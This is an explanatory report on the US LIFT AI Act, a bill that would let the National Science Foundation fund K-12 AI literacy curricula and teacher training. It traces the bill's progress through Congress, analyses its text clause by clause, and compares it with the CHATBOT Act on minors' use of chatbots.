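# The LIFT AI Act: a US Bill to Fund AI Literacy in Schools

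## What is the LIFT AI Act, and how far has it got?

The Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act, or LIFT AI Act, is a bill before the US Congress that would let the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, fund universities and nonprofit organizations to write AI literacy curricula for schools, train teachers and develop ways to assess what students have learned. The bill defines AI literacy as the age-appropriate knowledge and ability to use AI effectively, interpret its outputs critically, solve problems and mitigate risks. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, lead the Senate version (S. 4414). Representatives Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, lead the House version (H.R. 5584).

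The bill is not law. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 5584 by 34 votes to 1 in June 2026, and no later action on either version is known. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier LIFT AI Act lapsed this way in January 2025.

### What the bill would set up

In the US, K-12 means schooling from kindergarten to twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18. States and local school districts decide most of what K-12 schools teach, so Congress usually influences classrooms through funding rather than mandates. The LIFT AI Act would likewise have NSF fund teaching materials and training, and schools could choose whether to use them.

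NSF funds research and science education across the country, mostly through competitive grants. The bill calls a grant or similar funding an "award". According to PolicySoup's *LIFT AI Act*, a plain-English summary of H.R. 5584, colleges, universities and nonprofits would compete for the awards through merit review, NSF's usual way of choosing among proposals. Outside experts judge each proposal against criteria NSF has published, and NSF officials decide after considering those reviews. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026) that the bill authorizes NSF to create educational tools and curricula, though strictly the award recipients would create them.

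Congress uses one kind of law, an authorization, to permit an agency to run a program, and another, an appropriation, to supply the money, normally for one year at a time. The LIFT AI Act is an authorization. If it became law, NSF would have explicit permission to make these awards but would still need an appropriation to pay for them.

Even a large authorization can take years to turn into spending. The NSF AI Education Act, a much larger bill that the Science Committee approved on the same day as the LIFT AI Act, would authorize about $1.06 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, or $5.3 billion in all. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for lawmakers, used past spending by similar programs to predict how quickly NSF would spend the money. If Congress appropriates the full amount, CBO expects NSF to spend only $42 million in the first year and $2.8 billion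 in total by the end of 2031.

### The 2024 bill

The first LIFT AI Act, H.R. 9211, was introduced on July 30, 2024, and referred to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NSF. FastDemocracy's *LIFT AI Act*, a page on a bill-tracking website, lists eleven cosponsors from both parties, including Democrats Yadira Caraveo and Anna Eshoo and Republicans Claudia Tenney and James Baird.

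Six weeks later, on September 11, the committee held a markup, a meeting at which members debate, amend and vote on bills. It amended H.R. 9211 and ordered it reported, which means it agreed to send the bill to the full House. This was a voice vote, in which members call out their votes together, so there is no tally. Open States, a tracking site that draws on official congressional data, lists no later action.

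In a brief review, CBO found that H.R. 9211 would not affect revenues or direct spending, which is spending that does not need a yearly appropriation. It did not estimate what NSF might spend if Congress later appropriated money for the bill. CBO also found no mandates in the bill, so it would have placed no new legal duty on states, school districts or companies.

The estimate appears in CBO's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2024), dated December 18, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The House never voted on the bill, most likely because of a lack of time rather than opposition. A bill that leaves committee in mid-September of an election year has few working weeks left, and House leaders tend to use those weeks for government funding and other urgent measures.

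### The present bills

Kean and Amo introduced H.R. 5584 on September 26, 2025, nearly nine months into the new Congress. Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *LIFT AI Act*, lists one Republican backer, Kean, and three Democrats: Amo and one member each from New Jersey and New York. The bill went to the Science Committee, as its predecessor had, and stayed there for nine months.

Schiff and Rounds introduced their version, S. 4414, in the meantime. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), gives the date as April 28, 2026, though some press reports give April 29. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

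*Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2026), an announcement from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, presents the House and Senate versions as companion bills, which have the same or nearly the same text. Companion bills let committees in both chambers work on a proposal at once and show party leaders that it has support in both. They are still separate bills, and the House and Senate must pass one of them in identical words to make a law. In practice, either S. 4414 or H.R. 5584 would go to the president and the other would go no further.

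The senators presented the bill chiefly as a way to prepare students for work. The American Federation of Teachers and companies including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed it. Rounds also tied it to President Trump's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which he said had made clear the need to support American education and an AI-ready workforce. That link is useful because the bill will need the president's signature, but it is Rounds's reading of the framework and doesn't commit the White House to signing.

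### The June 2026 markup

The House Science Committee approved all ten AI bills it considered on June 25, 2026. According to a summary by the committee's Republicans, the vote was 34 to 1 on both the LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) and a bill on measuring the energy and water use of data centers, and unanimous on the other eight. The summary doesn't name the voters, and it is not clear who voted against the LIFT AI Act or why.

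The LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) was also the only one of the ten bills that the committee did not change, so it kept the wording that Kean and Amo had introduced the previous September. For most of the others, members adopted an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the whole text of a bill.

One member, California Democrat Luz Rivas, proposed an amendment to the bill, number 039, but withdrew it. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records the number and the withdrawal but not what Rivas proposed. Members often withdraw amendments in markups, either because they only wanted to put a concern on the record or in return for a promise of later talks.

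After the meeting, Rep. Zoe Lofgren was pleased with the outcome but unhappy with how the committee had reached it, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from her office. She said Republicans had defeated several Democratic priorities or barred them from consideration, with the threat that a whole bill might otherwise fail. She mentioned youth exposure to AI, data centers and community colleges. The last of these matches a vote that day, when the committee rejected an amendment to the NSF AI Education Act that would have allowed up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. Rivas also withdrew one amendment to the LIFT AI Act, a bill about schoolchildren, and another to the data center bill. These may be the other two priorities Lofgren meant, but confirming that would require the text of the amendments.

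Rep. Gabe Amo, who sits on the committee, celebrated the next day. *“May the Force Be With You!” Amo Secures Committee Passage* (2026), from his office, quotes him as saying that AI is "here to stay" and that the next generation must be ready for it.

After such a vote, a committee normally files a written report on the bill, with a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Neither appears to be public for H.R. 5584. The closest guide to its cost is CBO's short note on the 2024 bill, which had the same purpose.

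### The stall since June

Approval in committee does not guarantee a vote by the full House. The majority party's leaders choose most of the bills that reach the floor. As of September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached it (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House then went home early and was not due back until after the November midterm elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026).

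Speaker Mike Johnson, who has the most say over the House schedule, joined President Trump and technology executives at the White House on September 29. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. This suggests that House leaders are in no hurry to give AI floor time, though that may not decide the outcome for the LIFT AI Act, a small grant bill that regulates nobody.

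The House Science Committee Republicans' page for the bill, *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026), still listed its status as "Passed by Full Committee" in August. No floor vote is known to have taken place since the election. S. 4414 was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2026, and it is unclear whether that committee has acted on it since.

A quick vote remains possible. The House passes most uncontroversial bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The LIFT AI Act is a natural candidate after its 34 to 1 vote. The Senate can move even faster by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

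One senator's objection is enough to block unanimous consent. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Those attempts were part of a push for binding safeguards on AI, and an optional program of education grants gives a senator much less to object to. But one member of the House committee voted against the LIFT AI Act, and a lone opponent has far more power in the Senate.

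### Larger bills with similar text

Congress often enacts small bills by including them in bigger ones. Two House proposals from 2026 contain a measure that closely resembles the LIFT AI Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the Science Committee, is involved in both.

Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, on April 27, 2026, the day before the LIFT AI Act appeared in the Senate. Section 621, as Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) reproduces it, would let NSF make competitive, merit-reviewed awards to universities and nonprofits for K-12 AI literacy curricula and methods of evaluation. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. The rest of the bill covers subjects as varied as technical standards, whistleblower protection and penalties for fraud committed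 with AI, so the House sent it to seven committees. That gives many more people a chance to delay it than could delay the LIFT AI Act on its own.

The other proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing them, so it has no bill number. Section 211 includes much the same NSF awards as the LIFT AI Act but omits the sense of Congress. In both proposals, the definition of AI literacy ends with using AI safely and ethically, whereas the LIFT AI Act's definition ends with mitigating risks.

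School curricula are a minor part of the Great American AI Act. Its first title concerns the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and would also stop states from enforcing certain AI laws of their own for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call also reported an AI safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Being part of this bill could help or hurt the effort to fund AI literacy teaching. A minor provision can become law with little scrutiny as part of a major bill that party leaders want, but it fails if the bill does. Hardly any member will decide how to vote on state AI laws based on the section on schools.

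The annual defense authorization bill is the more dependable way to pass the LIFT AI Act, since Congress passes a defense bill every year. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, from which sections 621 and 211 take their definition of AI, became law this way, as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. It is unclear whether negotiators have considered the LIFT AI Act's text for this year's bill.

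### What happens in January 2027

The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse. If H.R. 5584 is among them, the committee's June 2026 vote would no longer count. A member of the next Congress could reintroduce the same text, but it would get a new number and go back to committee. The Senate companion bill would also have to start over.

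The 2024 bill suggests how much delay this can cause. The Science Committee approved H.R. 9211 in September 2024 and its successor in June 2026, more than 21 months later, although the proposal had met little visible opposition in between. A third attempt could move faster, because the committee has now twice voted for a bill of this kind and new sponsors could reuse the text. But the committee would not have to act quickly, and its membership and priorities may change with the new Congress. Lofgren said in June that she hoped the House would take up all ten bills before the current Congress ends, which is about four weeks away as of early December 2026.

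## What would the bill's text do, clause by clause?

S. 4414 would let NSF's director make awards for work on AI literacy teaching. It would not require NSF to spend anything, and it would place no duty on schools, states or companies. The official text is a few pages long. Section 1 names the bill, and Section 2 contains everything else in five subsections: a statement of opinion (a), the power to make awards (b), a list of what the awards could pay for (c), a line on NSF's programs (d) and the definitions (e).

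### The sense of Congress

Subsection (a) is a "sense of Congress", so none of its five points would bind anyone. The first is that AI is rapidly changing how people live and work. The second is that, to remain a global leader, the US should give young people the chance to learn to use and create AI. The third sets out a national policy of promoting AI literacy through schools, teacher training and early exposure to AI. The fourth is that strategic adversaries are pursuing AI for surveillance, weapons and economic competition, which makes an AI-literate public essential to US leadership.

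The fifth point is that awards should focus on skills that will stay relevant as AI changes, and should allow for students moving on to more advanced topics as they get older. This is sensible, since a lesson about one chatbot's features could be out of date before a school has finished testing it. But because this advice is in subsection (a), NSF could lawfully fund a curriculum that did neither.

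Much of this language almost certainly comes from *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order is five months older than H.R. 5584. The bill's first point is the same as the order's opening sentence, and its second point is the same as the order's second sentence, except that "we must" becomes "the United States should". The third point in the House bill matches the order's one-sentence statement of policy word for word, and the Senate bill changes only two phrases. The fourth and fifth points have no close counterpart in the order.

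Repeating the president's words may make the bill easier for Republicans to support, but it has little legal effect. If a later president revoked the order, the same sentence would remain in the LIFT AI Act, but it would only state an opinion.

### The power to make awards

The bill's legal effect comes almost entirely from subsection (b), under which the director "may" make awards. In US statutes, "may" normally gives an official a choice and "shall" imposes a duty. CBO followed this distinction in 2024, writing that the first LIFT AI Act "would authorize" NSF to make awards, while its *H.R. 9403, Expanding AI Voices Act* (2024) said that a different bill "would require" them. If S. 4414 became law, a director with other priorities could legally make no awards.

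Any awards the director made would have to be competitive and merit-reviewed, so NSF could not simply give the money to an organization it favored.

Under subsection (b), NSF would award the grants to colleges and nonprofits. 404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund ‘AI Literacy’ in Schools* quotes that subsection, but its subheading mistakenly describes the bill as awarding grants "to the National Science Foundation".

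Only "institutions of higher education", nonprofit organizations and consortia of them could receive awards, so companies are not eligible. School districts are almost certainly not eligible either, because a public district is a unit of government and not a nonprofit organization. *Materials development and methods research for mathematics, science, and engineering*, an older NSF law in the U.S. Code, supports this reading. Its 1985 provision for curriculum improvement grants lists businesses and local education agencies separately from nonprofits, which shows that Congress named companies and districts when it wanted them to be able to apply.

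School districts and companies could still take part through someone else's award. A university could pay a district for teachers' time or give it part of the grant as a subaward. A company could sell or donate software, advise on a curriculum or work as a contractor. A company's charitable foundation could apply for its own award if it is a nonprofit. The bill forbids none of this, so what is allowed would depend on NSF's ordinary grant rules.

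The awards must also support "research activities" to develop curricula, teaching materials, teacher training and methods of evaluation. This suits a project that designs a course and studies whether it works, but fits poorly with routine teaching costs, such as a permanent AI teacher or a district's yearly software fees. It is harder to predict how strictly NSF would apply the word "research", because some of the activities in the next subsection look more like ordinary training.

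### What the money could pay for

Subsection (c) lists seven uses for an award:

- writing curricula for use in or outside school that are learner-centered, built around projects and adaptable to individual students
- involving education officials, principals and teachers in professional learning about AI and its responsible use
- making tools that help teachers assess students' AI literacy
- designing and running courses and mentoring for educators, both in person and online
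- making hands-on learning tools
- adding AI literacy to existing curricula "where appropriate", including the responsible use of AI in learning
- any other activity that the director considers appropriate.

Funded activities "may include" the listed uses, so a project need not cover all of them, and the last item lets the director add others. The preference for project-based teaching is also optional, since NSF could fund a more traditional course under the seventh use.

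Most of the list concerns adults and materials. Two items cover training for educators, and none simply pays for lessons to students. Students would mostly encounter the program through a trained teacher or a new unit, or by taking part in a trial.

Subsection (d) lets the director make the awards "through new or existing programs". NSF could therefore add AI literacy to an existing call for proposals, although Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* reported that the bill would have NSF establish a program. Using an existing call would be quicker and need fewer new staff, but it would also make the law's effect difficult to see from outside, because NSF might have made some of the same awards anyway. The 2025 executive order similarly directed NSF to create training opportunities for teachers through existing programs.

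### What the text leaves out

S. 4414 does not specify a funding amount, a deadline for the first award, or a minimum number of awards. It would not require NSF to report to Congress on what it funded or whether students learned anything. Subsection (b) allows awards for developing "evaluation methods", but these would measure students' AI literacy, not the program's performance. The bill would permit NSF to fund learning materials and teacher training but not require it to, although House Science Committee Republicans say in their summary that the bill "funds" them.

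S. 4414 has no equivalent of several conditions that the 1985 law attaches to NSF's grants. Under that law, recipients must find matching money or contribute goods and services. For curriculum grants, NSF must make sure that state or local education agencies are involved. It must also spread resources fairly between regions as far as possible, make every effort to consider proposals that would help underserved groups, and include private school teachers. NSF could impose similar conditions through its own rules, and it already considers the wider benefits of the proposals it receives. But a future director could drop such conditions without asking Congress.

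One reason to leave this much to NSF is that AI is changing quickly, and detailed instructions from Congress could soon be out of date. But supporters would have few requirements to hold NSF to if it did nothing or gave most of the awards to a few well-known universities.

### The definitions, and how the House bill differs

Subsection (e) defines AI literacy and takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Awards could therefore support teaching about systems that recommend videos or screen job applications, as well as chatbots.

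"K-12 education" means elementary and secondary schools as defined in the main federal law on schools, including charter and nonprofit private schools. This definition does not quite match subsection (c), where the first permitted use extends to "informal" education, which normally means places such as museums and after-school clubs. NSF would probably read the permitted use broadly, since it has funded informal science education for decades.

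The House bill, H.R. 5584, has the same structure, award power and seven uses. Comparing the two official texts, S. 4414 and H.R. 5584, turns up five differences:

| Passage | S. 4414 (Senate) | H.R. 5584 (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of purpose | "elementary school and secondary school level" | "K through 12 level" |
| People whose AI literacy US policy promotes | "people in the United States" | "Americans" |
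| Future innovators | "AI innovators in the United States" | "American AI innovators" |
| "Institution of higher education" | Definition from the Higher Education Act of 1965 | No definition |
| Source of the AI definition | Short citation | Longer citation to the same law |

Only the fourth change could affect who gets money. The definition in the Senate bill covers public and nonprofit colleges, including community colleges, but not for-profit ones. Under the House bill, NSF would have to decide whether a for-profit college counts. The changes from "Americans" to "people in the United States" are in the nonbinding subsection (a). They avoid suggesting that the policy is only for citizens, but students' immigration status would not affect an award under either bill.

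None of this should be hard for the two chambers to reconcile.

### Federal limits on directing what schools teach

No clause would change what schools teach, though 404 Media also reported that the bill "would change the K-12 curriculum". A school would use an NSF-funded unit only if its state, district or teachers chose to. The bill has no means of reaching every student, though some of its supporters have implied that it would. In the announcement from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, Google's Anne Wall praised the bill for "expanding AI literacy to all students K-12", and Microsoft's Fred Humphries said it would ensure that AI literacy is part of every student's education.

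Most of the bans on federal involvement in curriculum apply to the Department of Education or to particular education laws, and they would not cover awards that NSF makes under the LIFT AI Act. *Consistent with Applicable Law*, an analysis from the education consulting firm EducationCounsel, describes the bans as a bright line and a long-standing point of bipartisan consensus, which is fair as a description of the politics.

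The General Education Provisions Act has the broadest wording. It bars "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States" from controlling a school's curriculum or textbooks, but only when they act under an "applicable program". The U.S. Code's *General Education Provisions Act* (2010) defines this as a program for which the Secretary or Department of Education has administrative responsibility, and the Congressional Research Service's *General Education Provisions Act (GEPA)* (2010) explains the term in the same way. NSF would run the LIFT AI awards itself, so the ban would not cover them.

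People have disagreed about whom the law applies to. Portner (1997) reported in *Curriculum Initiatives Often Seen Occupying Murky Federal Waters* that lawyers at several government departments thought it applied only to the federal education commissioner, whose office predated the present department. Diane Ravitch, a former assistant secretary of education, thought it seemed to apply to the whole federal government. The definition of "applicable program" makes Ravitch's reading hard to defend.

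Congress passed a similar ban when it created the Department of Education in 1979. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) reproduces the passage, which covers only programs run by the department's own officers.

The Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal law on schools, comes closer to restricting NSF. One section prohibits any federal officer or employee, including NSF's, from using grants to control a school's curriculum or to reward a school for adopting a particular one. But it protects only curricula that schools use to meet the Act's requirements, which center on subjects such as math, reading and science. The section probably wouldn't cover a stand-alone AI unit, but it might cover one within a state's required science course.

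A neighboring section, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on Federal Government and use of Federal funds*, bars the Department of Education from using money it receives under the Act to develop or endorse a curriculum. NSF faces no such ban on the curriculum writing that the LIFT AI Act would support, which is a practical advantage of having NSF make the awards, whether or not the sponsors intended it.

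Congress can extend these bans to NSF. The 1985 law applies the General Education Provisions Act's ban to every award made under it, but S. 4414 has no such clause. The sponsors would give up little by adding one, and it would directly address the worry about federal control.

Even without that clause, NSF could not order a school to teach anything. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and S. 4414 would give NSF no power over schools. Congress might not be able to grant such a power. Gwendolyn Gregory, a lawyer for the National School Boards Association, told Portner that a district fighting federal intrusion into its curriculum would have plenty of legal arguments. Gregory cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

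Federal money can still influence what schools teach. Portner reported that the government had at least partly funded most of the drug education programs then sold to schools. Chester Finn, another former assistant secretary of education, saw "a vast gray area" between providing information and dictating lessons. If NSF paid for the first well-tested AI literacy courses, many districts might adopt them because they were free and ready to use.

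NSF has had trouble here before. In the early 1970s it promoted *Man: A Course of Study*, an anthropology course for fifth and sixth graders. Scores of schools adopted it. The course then drew complaints in Congress about its material on the Netsilik Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, which one congressman said was full of references to adultery, cannibalism and wife swapping. Two laws that apply specifically to NSF date from this period:

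- U.S. Code's *Contracts for precollege science or engineering curriculum development activities*, from 1975, requires award recipients to let parents inspect all the teaching materials in any district that uses them.
- U.S. Code's *Issuance of instructions to grantees of pre-college curriculum projects*, from 1977, requires written approval from the school board before a curriculum project involves students.

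Both laws would matter more to a LIFT AI project than the better-known bans. The 1977 law covers any NSF-funded school curriculum project. The 1975 law covers only science and engineering curricula, so it would clearly apply to an AI unit in a computer science class, but less clearly to one in an English class.

### A hypothetical award, from proposal to classroom

Suppose the LIFT AI Act has become law. A state university and a nonprofit that trains teachers want to write a six-week unit that teaches seventh graders to check a chatbot's answers, and to test whether the unit works.

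Applicants first have to wait for Congress to fund NSF and for NSF's director to decide to spend some of that money on AI literacy. NSF can then publish a call for proposals, either for a new program or as part of an existing one, but the bill does not require it to. NSF would choose the deadline, the size of the awards and most of the conditions.

The university and the nonprofit apply together, as the law permits. They cannot include a school district as an equal member of their consortium, so they name a nearby district as a partner and budget for its teachers' time. A software company offers free accounts for the trial. Whether the applicants may accept the accounts depends on NSF's rules on conflicts of interest, the district's privacy policy, and state and federal law on children's data.

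Outside experts then review the proposal. The law requires merit review and competition, but NSF chooses the reviewers and the criteria. One reviewer objects that the unit relies too heavily on a single chatbot and will soon be out of date. The fifth point of the sense of Congress covers this concern, but it affects the result only if NSF and its reviewers give it weight. The applicants revise their plan to focus on checking claims against other sources, and NSF makes the award.

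The partners spend the first year writing the unit, a short test and a training course for teachers, all permitted uses under subsection (c). Under the 1977 law, the school board has to approve the trial in writing before any seventh grader takes part. The university's ethics board probably has to approve it too, because the project is research on children. Parents in the district can ask to see the materials. If the school board refuses, the partners have to find another district, and NSF cannot overrule the board.

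Ten schools agree to take part. Five teach the unit in the fall and five in the spring, so the researchers can compare students who have taken it with students who have not. The LIFT AI Act does not prescribe a study design or require NSF to publish the results, although NSF's general rules call for award recipients to share their findings.

Suppose the students who took the unit do better on the test. The university puts the materials online, and the award ends. The state then decides whether to add AI literacy to its academic standards, and in some states officials also approve the textbooks that schools may buy. The district decides whether to keep the unit, which lessons to cut to make room for it, and how to pay for training new teachers and replacing the free accounts. If the district drops the unit, it breaks no federal rule and loses no federal money under the LIFT AI Act.

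## How does it differ from the CHATBOT Act, introduced the same day?

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) would regulate companies that offer AI chatbots to people under 18, whereas the LIFT AI Act would fund teaching about AI without regulating anyone. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act on April 28, 2026 with Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Republican John Curtis of Utah, and Schiff. CHATBOT stands for Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology.

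### What the CHATBOT Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced, defines a child as anyone under 13 and a teen as anyone from 13 to 17. A child could use a chatbot only through a "family account", which gives a parent control of the settings. A teen could have an ordinary account, but the company would first have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent. It would also have to offer that parent a family account.

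With a family account, a parent could:

- limit the time a child spends with the chatbot
- turn off rewards, notifications, purchases and messages that the chatbot sends unprompted
- decide how long the chatbot may draw on a child's earlier messages
- read "a full record of the conversations and activity" and use tools to analyze it
- receive alerts when the child tries to get around the controls.

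All these settings would start at their most protective level, and the parent could relax them. If a teen's parent consents but declines a family account, the company would have to lock most of the settings at that level, and the parent would have no access to the teen's conversations. The bill doesn't specify the default time limit, so companies would have to choose one.

Companies could not use a minor's personal data for targeted advertising. They could still show an ad that responds to the minor's latest message, or one chosen by age alone.

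These duties apply when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, including when the circumstances should have made it obvious. The bill states that it does not require age verification, but critics expect companies to check ages anyway. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, in a letter to the committee opposing the bill (CCIA, 2026). They are probably right, since a company that mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult could face a lawsuit.

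The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would enforce the whole act. State attorneys general could sue over the rules on family accounts and consent, but not over the advertising ban. States could also pass stricter laws.

The CHATBOT Act also involves NSF, whose director would have to conduct or commission a study of how chatbots affect young people's relationships and social needs, including the effects of chatbots that flatter their users. The deadlines conflict, because NSF would have two years to do the study but only one year to report its findings to Congress.

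### The exemption for educational products

The CHATBOT Act's definition of a chatbot excludes AI whose outputs are "limited to an educational product or service". Such a product must mainly provide information, training or instruction "for the purpose of building any knowledge, skill, or craft". A tool that meets this test would be exempt from the entire act, including the advertising ban, but existing laws on student records and children's online privacy would still apply.

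An algebra tutor that discusses only algebra would clearly be exempt, so a school could give it to ten-year-olds without family accounts. A tutor built on a general-purpose model is a harder case, because it helps with algebra but will also chat with a lonely student. The word "limited" suggests that the exemption does not cover it. But the product might still "primarily" provide instruction, as its maker would argue.

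People disagree about which mistake is more likely. CCIA warns that the definition could cover educational services that pose little risk. Mote told the Senate's education committee that most software sold as "ed tech" is not built for education. If that is right, an exemption based on how companies describe their products would exempt many tools that differ little from ordinary chatbots. Companies have an interest in such gaps. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech firms are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

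Using a general chatbot such as ChatGPT in a lesson would not make it exempt. In the hypothetical seventh-grade unit on checking a chatbot's answers, students would mostly be 12 or 13. If each needed an account, the 12-year-olds would need family accounts and the 13-year-olds would need parental consent. A 12-year-old's parents could read everything the child typed in class. If a parent refused, the teacher would need another activity for that student.

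It is unclear whether a school could consent on parents' behalf under the CHATBOT Act. The FTC has long accepted this for classroom tools under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the 1998 law that requires parental consent before websites collect data from children under 13. The CHATBOT Act borrows COPPA's definition of consent, but requires it to come "from the parent of the teen" and has no clause on schools. AASA, the school superintendents' association, wants companies to give schools the same ability as parents to protect students' privacy and safety (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *KOSA is back with an education provision*, AASA also warns that child-safety laws without school provisions could lead companies to delete accounts that students need. The CHATBOT Act could have this effect, because companies would have to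 close existing teen accounts that lack parental consent.

Teachers could get around these rules by showing a chatbot to the class from their own accounts. Teens could use a chatbot that needs no account, since the consent rule for teens applies only when they create one. The bill covers only "public-facing" services, and a company might argue that an edition sold only to schools doesn't qualify.

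Many schools would probably find it easier to use a dedicated tutoring tool. That could make AI literacy harder to teach, because students would get less supervised practice with the general chatbots they are likely to use at home.

### The August 2026 vote and the amended bill

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on August 5, 2026. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that members first adopted a substitute text from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, along with two Kim amendments. The committee's press release claims "unanimous support", and Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, also reports that no one objected on the record.

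The substitute added duties about what chatbots tell minors. Many of these came from the SAFE KIDS Act, which Curtis and Schiff had announced in June. Cruz said companies would have to make "reasonable efforts" to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal ideation. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if there is a family account, notify the parents.

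The Office of Senator John Curtis describes stricter rules, saying the bill prohibits companies from providing obscene material to minors or materially assisting a suicide, and requires them to notify a parent whenever a minor asks about committing suicide. Under a flat ban, a company could break the law with one bad answer, while under a "reasonable efforts" rule it could defend itself in court by showing that it had taken sensible precautions. Cruz's version is more likely to match the bill's text, because the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, a joint announcement with Schatz, uses the same wording.

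None of these summaries mentions the educational exemption, so it is unclear whether it survived. Two days before the vote, CCIA complained that recent revisions had removed a "primary function" limit. That part of its letter discusses two AI bills, and it is unclear which one the complaint is about, but the CHATBOT Act as introduced did cover only services whose main function is to provide a chatbot. Without that limit, the act could also cover a chatbot inside a search engine or a school's learning platform.

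The full Senate is not known to have voted on the bill since. AASA had thought a vote could come as early as September, but expected differences with the House to make final passage uncertain. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in late June. The main dispute is over social media, because the House left out a "duty of care" that would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. This dispute could still hurt the CHATBOT Act's chances if leaders negotiate the children's bills together. Like the LIFT AI Act, the CHATBOT Act will lapse on January 3, 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

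### The two bills side by side

| | LIFT AI Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Only organizations that accept an award | Companies that offer chatbots to the public |
| What is compulsory | Nothing; NSF may make awards | Family accounts, parental consent, protective defaults and limits on advertising; the amended bill adds duties on obscenity and suicide |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, if Congress appropriates money | Companies pay to comply; agencies pay for enforcement and studies |
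| Enforcement | NSF's ordinary grant rules | FTC and, for some rules, state attorneys general |
| Progress | House Science Committee approved the House bill in June 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended bill in August 2026 |

Each bill has cleared one committee in one chamber. The Senate Commerce Committee has had both since April, but the LIFT AI Act was not on the agenda for its August 5 meeting (*Executive Session 24*, 2026).

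The CHATBOT Act would also require NSF to carry out the study of chatbots and relationships, whereas the LIFT AI Act's awards are optional. Neither bill supplies money for the work.

### Does teaching about AI complement regulation or replace it?

Schiff sponsors both bills and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) endorses both, so evidently neither sees a conflict between them. The bills address different problems. Protective default settings cannot help a student recognize that a fluent answer about the Civil War is wrong, and learning to spot the error gives the student no power over how the company uses the conversation to sell advertising. The CHATBOT Act's protections would also end at 18, but a habit of checking answers could continue into adulthood.

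The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, makes a version of this argument in a letter to the committee. CADE Project's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* summarizes the letter. CDT wants a general privacy law first. It says that until there is one, companies, families, researchers and policymakers must all help young people learn to use technology safely.

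The opposing argument is that literacy programs let companies pass responsibility to the people who use their products. A child who has had lessons on manipulative chatbots may be blamed for being manipulated, and schools have to find the time and money for the lessons. Curtis said after the August vote that parents "shouldn't have to carry this burden alone" and that platforms have a responsibility too. This argument is stronger for children, who have less control over the products than their parents do. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation*, written for an association of regional education agencies, Ellerson Ng (2026) also wants technology companies held accountable for the safety of AI tools in schools.

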